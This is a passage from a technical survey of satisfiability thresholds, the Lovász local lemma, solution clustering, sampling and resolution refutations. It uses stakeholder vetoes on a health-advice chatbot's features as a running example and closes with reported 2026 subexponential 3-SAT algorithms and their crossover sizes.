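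If every literal has the same sign, the inequality turns the first-moment average into a guaranteed minimum. For example, 20 yes/no choices give about a million policies, and a random list of 50 three-literal clauses leaves about 1,321 of them on average. Some lists leave far fewer, but a list of 50 whose literals all have the same sign always leaves at least this average.

A demand for usefulness is different because it becomes easier to meet as features are switched on. The inequality then reverses, and fewer policies pass both kinds of demand than we would expect if the demands were independent. Take a chatbot with four optional features: answering medical questions, handing cases to a nurse, keeping transcripts and sending reminders. Three stakeholders each forbid a different pair of adjacent features on this list from running together. If their vetoes were independent, we would expect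 6.75 of the 16 policies to survive, but eight do. If a patients' group then insists on at least two features, we would expect 5.5 of the eight to remain under independence, but only three do. If the group insists on three features, none remains.

Adding a few demands for usefulness to a long list of prohibitions can also leave no policy that satisfies them all. For random two-literal clauses on 100 choices, with 90% of literals "off", the large-system threshold is about 278 clauses. On average, 225 of these contain only "off" literals, 50 contain one of each and three contain only "on" literals. Switching everything off would satisfy all but those three. In a large system with the same proportions, adding slightly more clauses of every type makes it almost certain that no policy complies, even though only 1% of the clauses rule out switching everything off.

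### Opposed camps

Some panels divide into camps that disagree about what makes a policy good. In the one-factor model with a correlation of one half, suppose $a$ stakeholders like quality and $b$ dislike it, so their scores contain $-V$ instead of $V$. The dissenters might include a rival supplier that loses business when the chatbot works well. To pass, a policy's quality must be higher than $a$ of the other draws and lower than the remaining $b$. Counting the orders in which this happens gives a chance of

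$$\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

A single dissenter removes most of the benefit of agreement. With 1,000 policies, the expected number of compliant ones falls to one at 31 stakeholders instead of 999. With two dissenters, this happens between 12 and 13 stakeholders. If the two camps are equal in size, the limit is between eight and nine, slightly below the limit of ten for independent stakeholders. A designer who surveyed a panel with one dissenter might find that most pairs of stakeholders agree and wrongly expect the menu to survive hundreds of vetoes.

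Opposition can also be spread evenly across a panel, as when people divide a fixed budget and one person's gain is a loss for the others. If every pair of stakeholders has the same correlation, it can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which is only −0.11 for ten stakeholders. At that limit, Kabluchko and Zaporozhets's formulas give a zero chance of unanimous approval, because each policy's scores add up to zero and so can't all be positive. With a correlation of 0.1, a policy is about seven times as likely to satisfy all ten stakeholders as it would be if their scores were independent.

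### Half-spaces that share a direction

When requirements are half-spaces in a space of $d$ adjustable settings and each stakeholder is equally likely to accept either side, Wendel's theorem implies that the chance that some change satisfies everyone is one half at $2d$ stakeholders. If stakeholders draw their lists of weights independently from one continuous distribution, this balanced case gives the lowest chance. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, credit that result to Wagner and Welzl. A shared tendency to favor one side can therefore only raise the chance that some change satisfies everyone.

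How much correlation helps depends on $\alpha$, the probability that a random stakeholder objects to the least controversial direction of change. If $\alpha$ is zero, the designer can take that direction and satisfy everyone. Otherwise, Hayakawa and colleagues show that with $d$ settings and at least $3d/\alpha$ stakeholders, the chance that any direction satisfies everyone is below $1/2^d$. With ten settings and $\alpha$ at 10%, that chance falls to one half between 20 and 300 stakeholders.

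*On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (Kuchelmeister, 2024) gives a tighter limit for large systems when the weights are normally distributed except for a lean along one direction. If 10% of stakeholders oppose that direction, the limit is at most about 20 stakeholders per setting, compared with 30 from the general result.

Statisticians have found the exact threshold for several such models because the same question arises when they classify data. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) studied when logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, has no best-fitting solution. This happens when a plane perfectly separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, which is mathematically the same as a set of half-spaces sharing a direction. They proved that the chance of a solution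 existing changes sharply at a certain ratio of settings to cases, which depends on how strongly the outcomes follow a common direction.

Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, also studied lists of weights that vary around a shared average. They found a sharp step, and the system can accommodate more than two stakeholders per setting before reaching it. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) gives a formula that also covers groups with different averages, so it suits camps of stakeholders.

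Suppose each weight has a random part with a standard deviation of one, and each list of weights also has a common part of length $s$. The common part points one way for the main camp and the opposite way for the other. If all boundaries pass through the current system, the formula reduces to

$$\kappa^*=\min_t\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(0,\;\sqrt{1+t^2}\,G+s\,t\,\sigma\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $G$ is a standard normal variable, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ for members of the main camp and $-1$ for members of the other. The number $t$ measures how closely a compromise follows the main camp's direction. In a large system, the limit is $1/\kappa^*$ stakeholders per setting.

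| Length of the common part | Main camp members who object to their own camp's direction | Limit with one camp | Limit with 10% in an opposite camp | Limit with equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2% | 20.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A lean this strong can be hard to see by comparing two stakeholders. With 100 settings and a common part of length 2, the correlation between two stakeholders' lists of weights is only about 4%, yet the limit rises from 200 stakeholders to about 2,070. About 47 of those 2,070 would object to a change in the camp's own direction, but the designer can usually adjust the other settings to find a change that satisfies everyone.

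If 10% of the panel belongs to an opposite camp, the limit falls to about 330. Even extremely strong shared preferences then raise it only to about 390, because the designer can't move very far in the majority's direction without losing the minority's approval.

With equal camps, the limit is 200, the same as for stakeholders with nothing in common. If a fair coin decides each stakeholder's camp, the condition that Kabluchko and Tarasov state for Wendel's theorem holds exactly, however far apart the camps are. The camps oppose each other along one direction, and the other 99 leave room for compromise. Compromise is impossible if two stakeholders weigh every setting in exactly opposite proportions. For example, if an insurer cares only about keeping transcripts longer and a privacy advocate cares only about deleting them sooner, no adjustment of the other 99 settings will satisfy both.

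## Does it matter which issues the vetoes touch?

A compliant policy exists, however many vetoes there are, as long as no veto shares yes/no choices with too many others. If the vetoes are concentrated on a few choices, a much shorter list than usual can rule out every policy.

### When vetoes can multiply without limit

Suppose a designer settles every yes/no choice by tossing a coin. Let $q$ be the highest chance that the resulting policy breaks any particular veto, and let $D$ be the largest number of other vetoes with which any one veto shares a choice. By the Lovász local lemma, at least one policy passes every veto if

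$$e\,q\,(D+1)\le 1,$$

where $e\approx2.718$. The total number of vetoes doesn't appear in the condition. Paul Erdős and László Lovász proved the lemma in 1975, with a slightly different condition. The coin tosses are only a device for the proof. Thresholds for random lists describe what almost always happens, but the lemma covers every list that meets its condition, even one that opponents of the system wrote together in order to block it.

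Sason (2026), in *The Lovász Local Lemma*, gives a proof that adds the vetoes one at a time. Suppose a random policy passes all the vetoes so far. The proof shows by induction that it breaks the next one with probability at most $1/(D+1)$. Earlier vetoes that share no choice with the new one have no effect on it, so given those alone, the chance of breaking it is still at most $q$. At most $D$ earlier vetoes do share a choice with it. By the induction hypothesis, the policy passes all of these with probability at least

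$$\left(1-\frac{1}{D+1}\right)^D\ge\frac1e.$$

If an event has probability at least $1/e$, learning that it happened multiplies the probability of any other event by at most $e$. The policy therefore fails the new veto with probability at most $eq$, which is at most $1/(D+1)$ by the lemma's condition. After $m$ vetoes, the probability that the policy has passed them all is at least $(D/(D+1))^m$, which is positive but may be tiny.

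A veto clause with ten literals fails with probability $1/1024$, so each one can share choices with up to 375 others without ruling out every policy. With 1,000 such vetoes, at least 7% of all policies comply. With a million, the guaranteed share is only about one in $10^{1157}$, but that still means at least one policy complies.

The lemma is much weaker for short clauses. With three literals per clause, it guarantees a solution only if each veto shares choices with at most one other. Gebauer, Szabó and Tardos (2010), in *The Local Lemma is asymptotically tight for SAT*, credit Craig Tovey with a better result: a list of three-literal clauses always has a solution if no choice appears in more than three of them. Each veto can then overlap with up to six others. By Hall's theorem, the designer can reserve a different choice for each veto and set it to satisfy that veto. If choices can appear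 in four clauses, some lists have no solution.

For clauses with ten literals, *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses the lemma to derive a limit of 38 clauses per choice. Gebauer and colleagues raise this to 68 with a refined version of the lemma, in which two clauses count as overlapping only if opposite answers to some choice would satisfy them. In their proof, the more clauses a "yes" on a choice would satisfy, the less often its coin comes up "yes". A clause that relies on the answer that satisfies fewer clauses conflicts with many others, so it needs the better odds.

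Gebauer and colleagues also construct unsolvable lists showing that, for long clauses, no guarantee based only on how often each choice appears can be much stronger. A list in which every choice appears in 68 ten-literal clauses has 6.8 clauses per choice. Random lists of such clauses remain solvable up to about 709 clauses per choice, so a panel can satisfy about a hundred times as many vetoes if nobody has arranged them to conflict.

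The lemma shows that a compliant policy exists but not how to find one. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, proved that a simple procedure finds one. The designer settles every choice by coin toss, then repeatedly picks any broken veto and tosses again for the choices it mentions, until no veto is broken. New tosses can break neighbouring vetoes, but under the lemma's condition the designer repairs each veto at most $1/D$ times on average. For a million ten-literal vetoes with $D=375$, that means an average of at most about 2,700 repairs in total.

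*Encoding Arguments* (2016) uses data compression to explain why an earlier version of the procedure, from *A constructive proof of the Lovasz Local Lemma* (2008), soon stops. Each repair of a ten-literal veto uses ten coin tosses. Only one combination of answers triggers a given veto, so knowing which veto was repaired reveals the ten answers before the repair. Anyone who has the final policy and the order of the repairs can therefore work backwards and recover every toss. If each veto overlaps with fewer than 128 others, recording which one comes next takes fewer than ten bits. The record of a long run would then be shorter than the random tosses it encodes, which is almost always impossible.

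### When a few choices attract most of the vetoes

The local lemma is no help when many vetoes concern the same choice. Friedrich, Krohmer and colleagues (2017), in *Bounds on the Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Distributed Random SAT*, studied random clauses that mention some choices far more often than others. In their model, the share of choices that appear at least $d$ times is roughly proportional to $d^{1-\beta}$. A smaller exponent $\beta$ means that a few popular choices account for more of the list. They proved that a large list is almost certainly unsolvable, at any fixed number of clauses per choice, if

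$$\beta<\frac{2k-1}{k-1}.$$

This limit is 3 for two-literal clauses, 2.5 for three literals and about 2.1 for ten.

The reason is that the $k$ most popular choices keep turning up together. Each fills a share of the literals that shrinks like $n^{-(\beta-2)/(\beta-1)}$, so the number of clauses that mention exactly these $k$ choices changes in proportion to

$$n^{\,1-k(\beta-2)/(\beta-1)}.$$

The exponent is positive when $\beta$ is below the limit. In a large enough system, these clauses include all $2^k$ combinations of "yes" and "no", so every way of settling the $k$ choices breaks one of them.

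"Large enough" can mean very large. With one three-literal clause per choice and $\beta=2.2$, there must be about ten million choices before the three most popular have an even chance of having all eight of their combinations ruled out. At $\beta=2.4$, there must be about $10^{19}$. Other small conflicts can arise with fewer choices, but the theorem is a poor guide for a panel that disputes a hundred.

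Above the limit, a list with few enough clauses per choice almost certainly has a solution. To prove this, Friedrich, Krohmer and colleagues keep only the two least popular choices in each clause and show that these stricter clauses can still all be satisfied together. Uneven popularity still seems to lower the threshold. For three-literal clauses, their upper bound is 3.71 clauses per choice at $\beta=2.6$ and 4.08 at $\beta=2.9$, while the same method gives 4.67 when all choices are equally popular.

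Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy (2017) estimated in *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* how many clauses are enough for a conflict. If the $i$-th most popular of $n$ choices has popularity proportional to $i^{-b}$, and each clause has $k$ literals, the number is at most of order $n^{(1-b)k}$. With $k=3$ and $b=0.8$, a thousandfold increase in $n$ raises this bound only 63-fold.

### Sudden and gradual failure with two literals

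For two-literal clauses, Friedrich and Rothenberger (2019), in *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT*, worked out the effect of any pattern of popularity. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a random literal concerns choice $i$. If no single choice dominates, the chance of a solution drops sharply at

$$m=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_n^2}$$

clauses. The denominator is the chance that two random literals concern the same choice. When all choices are equally popular, it is $1/n$, which gives the usual threshold of one clause per choice. If half of all literals concern just 10 of 100 choices, the formula puts the limit at 36 clauses instead of 100.

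Omelchenko and Bulatov (2019), in *Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Random 2-SAT in Configuration Model*, extend an earlier criterion that a designer could check by counting how many clauses mention each choice. The designer would then divide the average of the squared counts by the average count. A large random list of clauses almost certainly has a solution if this ratio is below 3 and almost certainly has none if it is above 3. The ratio is 2 if every choice appears twice, but 6.5 in a list of the same length where 90% of choices appear once and the rest appear eleven times.

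The ratio matters because it affects how chains of forced answers spread. A chain is more likely to reach a popular choice than an unpopular one, and from a popular choice it spreads to more clauses. At a ratio of three, each forced answer forces one more answer on average.

The decline becomes gradual when vetoes touch one choice so often that its $p_i^2$ makes up a fixed share of the sum over all choices. Friedrich and Rothenberger trace this to conflicts among four clauses that involve only two or three choices. The health-advice chatbot's four vetoes, which all mention the handover to a nurse, have this form.

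In an extreme case, every veto mentions the handover and one of 100 other choices picked at random, with random signs. The chance of a compliant policy then falls gradually, from about 90% with 26 vetoes to 50% with 47 and 10% with 73. These numbers of vetoes grow with the square root of the number of choices, so in larger systems too, reaching 10% takes nearly three times as many vetoes as reaching 90%. A designer would get more warning than with evenly spread vetoes, but the chance would start to fall after far fewer vetoes.

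### Vetoes that stay within small groups of choices

Vetoes can also cluster without any choice being especially popular. A hospital's billing staff might object only to combinations of billing settings, and its emergency staff only to combinations of emergency settings. Barak-Pelleg, Berend and Saunders (2019), in *A Model of Random Industrial SAT*, divide $n$ choices into groups of equal size $h$. At least a fixed share of the clauses have $k$ literals that all come from one group, picked at random. The effect depends on how the groups grow with the system:

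- If $h$ stays fixed, the list almost certainly becomes unsolvable once the number of clauses grows faster than $n^{1-1/2^k}$, or $n^{7/8}$ for three literals. This is a vanishing number of clauses per choice, so the threshold density is zero.
- The threshold density is also zero if $h$ grows more slowly than $\ln n$.
- If $h$ is at most proportional to $\ln n$ and every clause stays within a group, large lists become unsolvable at densities slightly below the best upper limit for ordinary random clauses.
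- If $h$ grows in proportion to $n$, so that the number of groups stays fixed, the usual threshold applies, even when every clause stays within a group.

Suppose each group has three choices, the smallest number possible, and there is one three-literal veto per choice, so a group receives three vetoes on average. A group fails if its vetoes forbid all eight combinations of its choices, which has a probability of about 1 in 11,000. A compliant policy exists only if no group fails.

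| Groups of three choices | Vetoes | Chance that a compliant policy exists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.01% |

Every row has the same number of vetoes per choice, which is less than a quarter of what random three-literal clauses can reach when they aren't confined to groups. The larger systems fail because they contain more groups, any one of which can make the whole system fail. Barak-Pelleg and colleagues compare this to throwing balls into bins, where some bin gets far more than its share if there are enough bins. The threshold of zero again applies only to enormous systems. With one veto for every ten choices, only about one group in 300 billion would fail.

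The local lemma limits the number of vetoes in the most crowded part of the list, while a low clause density limits only the average. In the example, eight vetoes can block a group but seven can't, because any list of fewer than $2^k$ clauses with $k$ literals has a solution, as *Unsatisfiable Linear CNF Formulas Are Large and Complex* (2009) notes. Allowing at most seven vetoes per group would therefore guarantee a compliant policy for any number of groups. With 100,000 groups, this rule could allow 700,000 vetoes, whereas 300,000 vetoes placed on those groups at random would almost certainly leave no compliant policy. When stakeholders' concerns fall into separate areas, a cap on vetoes in each area is therefore more useful to a designer than a cap on the total.

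With two-literal clauses, even fairly large groups lower the threshold. Just below the usual threshold of one clause per choice, a group of $h$ choices fails with a probability proportional to $1/h$. There are $n/h$ groups, so the expected number of failures is proportional to $n/h^2$. Barak-Pelleg and colleagues proved that if every clause stays within a group, the threshold remains at one when $h$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$ and drops below one when $h$ grows more slowly.

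Real concerns may overlap instead of falling into separate groups. A veto about how long to keep transcripts might also involve privacy settings, and a veto about privacy settings might involve advertising. Bläsius, Friedrich and colleagues (2020) model this in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Geometry on the Proof Complexity* by giving every choice and every clause a random position in space. Each clause tends to mention choices near it, and a parameter called the temperature controls how often it mentions more distant ones.

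They proved that if the temperature is below one and no choice is too dominant, a large list almost certainly contains an unsolvable group of clauses whose size doesn't grow with the system. This holds for any fixed number of clauses per choice, and a computer can find such a group in $O(n\log n)$ time.

At zero temperature, every clause mentions exactly the $k$ choices nearest to it. With 1,000 choices, there are 166 million possible sets of three, but very few consist of the three choices nearest to some point. Bläsius and colleagues show that the average number of such sets is at most proportional to $n$, the number of choices. When the number of clauses is also proportional to $n$, some set in a large system will receive all $2^k$ combinations of signs. At higher temperatures below one, a fixed share of clauses still mention exactly their $k$ nearest choices. Bläsius and colleagues caution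 that when there are few clauses per choice, $n$ must be very large before the result applies.

### Whose demands collide

When no policy passes, the designer will want to know which vetoes conflict. A conflict core is a group of vetoes that no policy can satisfy together, but dropping any one makes the rest compatible. Helly's limit on the size of such groups doesn't apply to yes/no choices, where a core of $k$-literal vetoes has at least $2^k$ members. The chatbot's four two-literal vetoes form a core of this minimum size.

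Cores are much larger when the clauses are spread evenly over the choices. Scott and Sorkin (2010), in *Structure of random r-SAT below the pure literal threshold*, cite Chvátal and Szemerédi's proof that a random list above the satisfiability threshold almost certainly contains no small core. With three or more literals per clause, the smallest core grows in proportion to the number of choices. Scott and Sorkin's own bound implies that, for a million choices and three-literal clauses at the threshold density, the chance of a core with fewer than 200 vetoes is below 2%, and the smallest core may be far larger.

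If each of those vetoes came from a different stakeholder, any 200 stakeholders could almost certainly agree on a policy, even when the whole panel could not. Smaller meetings would not reveal the deadlock, and the designer could not trace it to a few people with incompatible demands.

Random lists with far fewer clauses are very rarely unsolvable. Scott and Sorkin show that when one is, the cause is almost always a single small core. For three-literal clauses, they define a core's excess as twice its number of clauses minus its number of choices. The chance that a core with excess $x$ appears shrinks like $n^{-x}$, where $n$ is the number of choices in the whole list. Every core has more clauses than choices, and a three-literal core has at least eight clauses, so the lowest possible excess is nine, for eight clauses on seven choices. Doubling the number of choices in the list makes such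 a core about 512 times rarer.

In power-law lists, the size of the core depends on the exponent. Below the critical exponent, $2^k$ vetoes on the $k$ most popular choices are enough to rule out every policy. Above it, cores grow with the system, as they do when vetoes are spread evenly. This follows from the lower bounds that Bläsius and colleagues proved on the length of proofs of unsolvability.

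When vetoes stay within small groups of choices, conflicts are much easier to locate. In the example with 100,000 groups of three choices, about nine groups fail on average. The designer can check each group separately, find the eight forbidden combinations in each failed group, and raise the problem with the people who vetoed them. The other groups, which contain nearly all of the 300,000 vetoes, need no renegotiation.

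## Can a compliant policy be found, or its absence proved?

A designer who knows the threshold can judge how likely a compliant policy is to exist. Finding one is a separate task, and so is proving to the stakeholders that none exists.

For several kinds of veto, a computer can quickly find a compliant policy or prove that none exists. With two-literal clauses, it follows the chains of forced answers. With half-spaces or lotteries, it uses linear programming. Parity constraints are linear equations, so it can solve them by eliminating one unknown at a time. For clauses with three or more literals, nobody knows a method that is fast on every list, and for long clauses the known fast methods fail while the number of vetoes is still well below the threshold.

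### Clusters of compliant policies

Suppose a chatbot runs in 100 regions arranged in a circle, and each region's regulator vetoes any policy that keeps transcripts in the next region but not in its own. The only compliant policies are to keep transcripts in every region or in none. A designer who switches from one to the other a region at a time triggers at least one veto until the last region has changed. A designer who settles each region separately might keep transcripts in region 1 but not in region 50. Those two choices trigger no veto by themselves, but no compliant policy contains both.

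In this example, following the chain of if-then rules soon reveals the problem. Random lists of longer clauses have a similar structure but no such chain. As the density rises, their compliant policies split into exponentially many groups called clusters. A designer can move within a cluster by changing a few answers at a time, but policies in different clusters differ on many answers.

*Reconstruction and Clustering in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Montanari, Restrepo and Tetali, 2009) gives two informal explanations of why this makes simple search fail. One is that the set of solutions becomes too complicated for simple algorithms to represent. The other is that distant choices become correlated, which an algorithm that looks only at nearby clauses can't detect. It may fix some answers to match one cluster and others to match another, then reach a contradiction only much later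 because no compliant policy has both.

To leading order, clusters appear at a density of

$$\frac{2^k\ln k}{k}$$

clauses per choice. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee, which Coja-Oghlan published in 2010 under the name FIX, finds a solution in polynomial time up to the same density. Compliant policies exist up to about $2^k\ln 2$. For $k=10$, these formulas give 236 and 710 clauses per choice, ignoring corrections that matter less as $k$ grows. With 100 choices and five clauses per stakeholder, that means about 4,700 stakeholders for the algorithm and 14,200 for existence. In between, a compliant policy almost certainly exists in a large system, but no known method is guaranteed to find it in reasonable time. The ratio of the two densities is $k\ln 2/\ln k$, which is 3 for ten literals and 15 for a hundred.

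There is evidence that the gap is real, though it could also mean that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail at or before a constant multiple of the clustering density. One family is low-degree algorithms, which calculate their answers from the clauses using low-degree polynomials. These failures led to the conjecture, still open, that for long clauses no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds much beyond the clustering density.

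Some methods still work when solutions cluster. Montanari and colleagues list parity constraints among the problems with clustered solutions, but elimination solves them easily because it works with all the equations together. The gap is also much smaller for short clauses. Montanari and colleagues report that in experiments, survey propagation, an algorithm based on the cavity method, finds solutions to random three-literal lists extremely close to the threshold. The proven guarantee for three literals reaches only 3.52 clauses per choice.

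### Moving between compliant policies

A designer who has one compliant policy may want to replace it with another, perhaps because it costs less to run. If the system is already in use, it would be convenient to change one answer at a time without ever breaking a veto. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT*, worked out when this is possible for long clauses. Applying their theorem to a deployed AI system is an interpretation. They write the density as

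$$\frac{2^k}{k}\left(\ln k+\ln\ln k+c\right)$$

and show what happens as $c$ increases:

- **Up to about 0.871**, single changes connect almost all compliant policies. Given two picked at random, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a path between them whose length is at most proportional to the number of choices, and every policy along it complies.
- **From about 0.96**, the compliant policies shatter into groups that each contain a vanishing share of the total. Any path of single changes from one group to another passes through a policy that breaks a number of vetoes proportional to the size of the system.
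- **Until $c$ is slightly above 1**, the designer can still reverse any one answer in a typical compliant policy. This takes a short sequence of changes, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, and no veto is broken on the way.
- **Beyond that**, most answers are rigid. Reversing one of them means changing a fixed share of all the others.

In the middle of this range, a designer can reverse any answer with a few changes, but almost all compliant policies are in other groups and remain out of reach.

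The value 0.871 is also where distant answers become informative. Take a random compliant policy and hide the answer to one choice along with the answers to all choices near it. Below this density, the remaining answers give almost no information about the hidden one beyond what the clauses already give, while above it they remain informative at any distance. The physicists had earlier calculated that this change happens at a value of $c$ that approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so it happens at a slightly lower density than they predicted.

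Stronger correlations appear just below the satisfiability threshold. In *Belief Propagation on the Random k-SAT Model*, Coja-Oghlan, Müller and Ravelomanana (2020) studied a version in which policies may break clauses but are heavily penalized for each one. They proved that, for long clauses, even two choices picked at random have correlated answers when the number of clauses per choice is less than about 0.19 below the threshold. In that range, belief propagation, which estimates the number of solutions by passing messages between clauses and choices, no longer gives good estimates.

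### Sampling the compliant policies

A search algorithm may keep returning the same unusual kind of policy. If it finds ten compliant policies that all keep transcripts, the designer can't tell whether most compliant policies keep transcripts or the algorithm is biased towards those that do. The designer could find out with a sampler that picks each compliant policy with nearly equal probability, because the share of its samples that keep transcripts estimates the share among all compliant policies.

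He and colleagues proved that such a sampler exists for random lists with up to $2^k/k^{16}$ clauses per choice. It first sets aside a core of the choices that appear in many clauses and those they strongly influence. If the system has $n$ choices, the core almost certainly splits into pieces of at most $\log_2 n$ choices, so each piece has at most $n$ combinations of answers. The sampler repeatedly redraws the answers for one piece at a time, accounting for their effect on the rest of the system, and then fills in the choices outside the core.

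An earlier method from 2025 reached similar densities, but the power of $n$ in its running time increased with both $k$ and the density. The new sampler's running time grows only slightly faster than $n^2$. However, the proof requires clauses with at least $2^{20}$ literals, so a single veto would need over a million conditions. He and colleagues describe this number and the power of 16 as conservative. For vetoes that people might write, the result shows only that quick sampling is possible in principle at densities exponential in $k$.

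### Proving that no policy complies

To prove that a compliant policy exists, it is enough to present one and let each stakeholder check it against their vetoes. Proving that none exists is harder because the proof has to rule out all $2^n$ policies.

Most solvers build such a proof with a single rule, called resolution. If one clause requires "$v$ or $w$" and another requires "not $v$ or $u$", then every compliant policy must satisfy "$w$ or $u$". A refutation applies this rule until it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For the health-advice chatbot, three steps are enough:

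1. The hospital requires "does not answer medical questions, or hands urgent cases over", and the patients' group requires "answers medical questions, or hands urgent cases over". Together they give "hands urgent cases over".
2. The insurer requires "does not hand cases over, or keeps transcripts", and the privacy advocate requires "does not hand cases over, or does not keep transcripts". Together they give "does not hand cases over".
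3. The two results contradict each other, which gives the empty clause.

Any stakeholder can check these steps without trusting the designer or going through all eight policies.

Standard solvers produce such proofs by conflict-driven clause learning, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*. The solver makes one choice at a time and uses unit clause propagation to fill in forced answers. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver backs up and adds a new clause that records the cause. It can derive each new clause by resolution, so when it reports that no solution exists, the clauses it has learned form a refutation. However it picks its choices, the solver can't reach that result in fewer steps than the shortest refutation has.

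Mull and colleagues cite a proof that, for a certain range of densities above the threshold, even the shortest resolution refutation of a random unsolvable list is almost certainly exponentially long. This fits with the absence of small conflict cores in such lists, since a conflict among a few vetoes would have a short refutation.

Solvers still handle many large lists from industry, and researchers have looked for the structure that makes this possible. Mull and colleagues show that one candidate, community structure, isn't enough on its own. In a list with this structure, the choices fall into communities, and few clauses link different ones. They studied random lists in which a fixed share of clauses stay inside one community and the rest connect several. If the number of communities grows more slowly than about $n^{1/10}$, unsolvable lists still almost certainly need exponentially long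 refutations. Their experiments suggest that the same holds with many more communities.

With so few communities, each one is a large system, unlike the groups of three choices in the earlier example, so knowing which community contains a conflict doesn't make the conflict much easier to prove. For example, a panel's vetoes might divide into "privacy" and "safety", with hundreds of choices in each.

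### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The limits on resolution leave open whether some other method could be faster. For almost three decades, many computer scientists assumed that no method could be much faster on the hardest lists. Impagliazzo and Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, states that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves every three-literal list in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. Roughly, adding some fixed number of choices doubles the worst-case time, however large the system is.

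OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. Both companies' algorithms count the solutions of a list in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

time. The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of it. On average, the number of extra choices needed to double the time therefore increases without limit.

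*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The example has three yes/no choices and two clauses, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight possible policies comply with both. Both clauses include choice 2, so we can't count the solutions to each clause separately and multiply.

The method loosens the link gradually. In the second clause, it replaces choice 2 with a blend of $1-T$ parts choice 2 and $T$ parts choice 3, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. The count then becomes $5-2T$. At $T=1$, the second clause involves only choice 3, and the count is the product of two smaller counts, $3\times1=3$. The slope there is $-2$, so following the line back to $T=0$ gives 5, the true count. Large lists require curves of much higher degree and have many more links to loosen, but the algorithm still counts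 where the problem nearly splits into separate, smaller problems, then works back to the original.

Anthropic's algorithm divides the clauses into groups and gives each group its own copy of the choices it shares with other groups. It links the groups with tests that the copies agree. It then rewrites these tests as sums and differences of simpler terms, evaluates each term in whatever order takes the least computation, merges groups, and repeats the process on the smaller problem.

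Both algorithms can also prove that no policy complies, by returning a count of zero. On large enough random lists, they would take less time than any solver based on resolution. The lower bound on resolution still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds if not thousands of other results did depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). They propose to base these results instead on the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove SH equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves every three-literal list in $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ time, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim, because $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{0.99}$, or $n$ raised to any other fixed power below one.

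Most of the restated results are only slightly weaker. For example, Independent Set asks for the largest group of items with no two in conflict, such as features that can all run together. The stronger hypothesis used before implied that no algorithm could solve it in $2^{o(n)}$ time for $n$ items, while the older, weaker one rules out only $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ time.

The new algorithms also work for some of these problems, including Independent Set. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies others that don't clearly benefit, mainly because their solutions must be connected. The natural way to write that condition as clauses uses on the order of $n\log n$ yes/no choices, which is too many for the new running time to be faster than $2^n$.

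### Where the new algorithms would overtake the old

A bound like $2^{o(n)}$ describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates the sizes at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older ones, then reduces those sizes by improving parts of the construction. The first three rows of the table compare algorithms that count solutions. The last row compares Anthropic's algorithm with one that only decides whether a solution exists.

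| Three-literal lists | Crossover for the original algorithm | Crossover after improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clause per choice | $2^{33{,}858}$ clauses | about $2^{420}$ clauses |
| 2 clauses per choice | $2^{68{,}364}$ clauses | $2^{1{,}551}$ clauses |
| 4.26 clauses per choice | $2^{552{,}042}$ clauses | $2^{10{,}766}$ clauses |
| Any density | $2^{2.2\times10^{12}}$ choices | $2^{8.6\times10^{9}}$ choices (estimate) |

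The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, or about $2^{266}$, so nobody could write down a list of even the smallest size in the table. The true crossovers are higher, because Majdoddin counted only the largest term in each running time.

The sizes are this large because each round of Anthropic's method cuts the exponent by only about 30%, while the number of groups it needs grows to roughly twice as many digits. Cutting the exponent to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many digits. Majdoddin proves that, for general three-literal lists, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's could beat the older ones below about $2^{6000}$ choices, whatever its constants, so a practical version would need a different idea.

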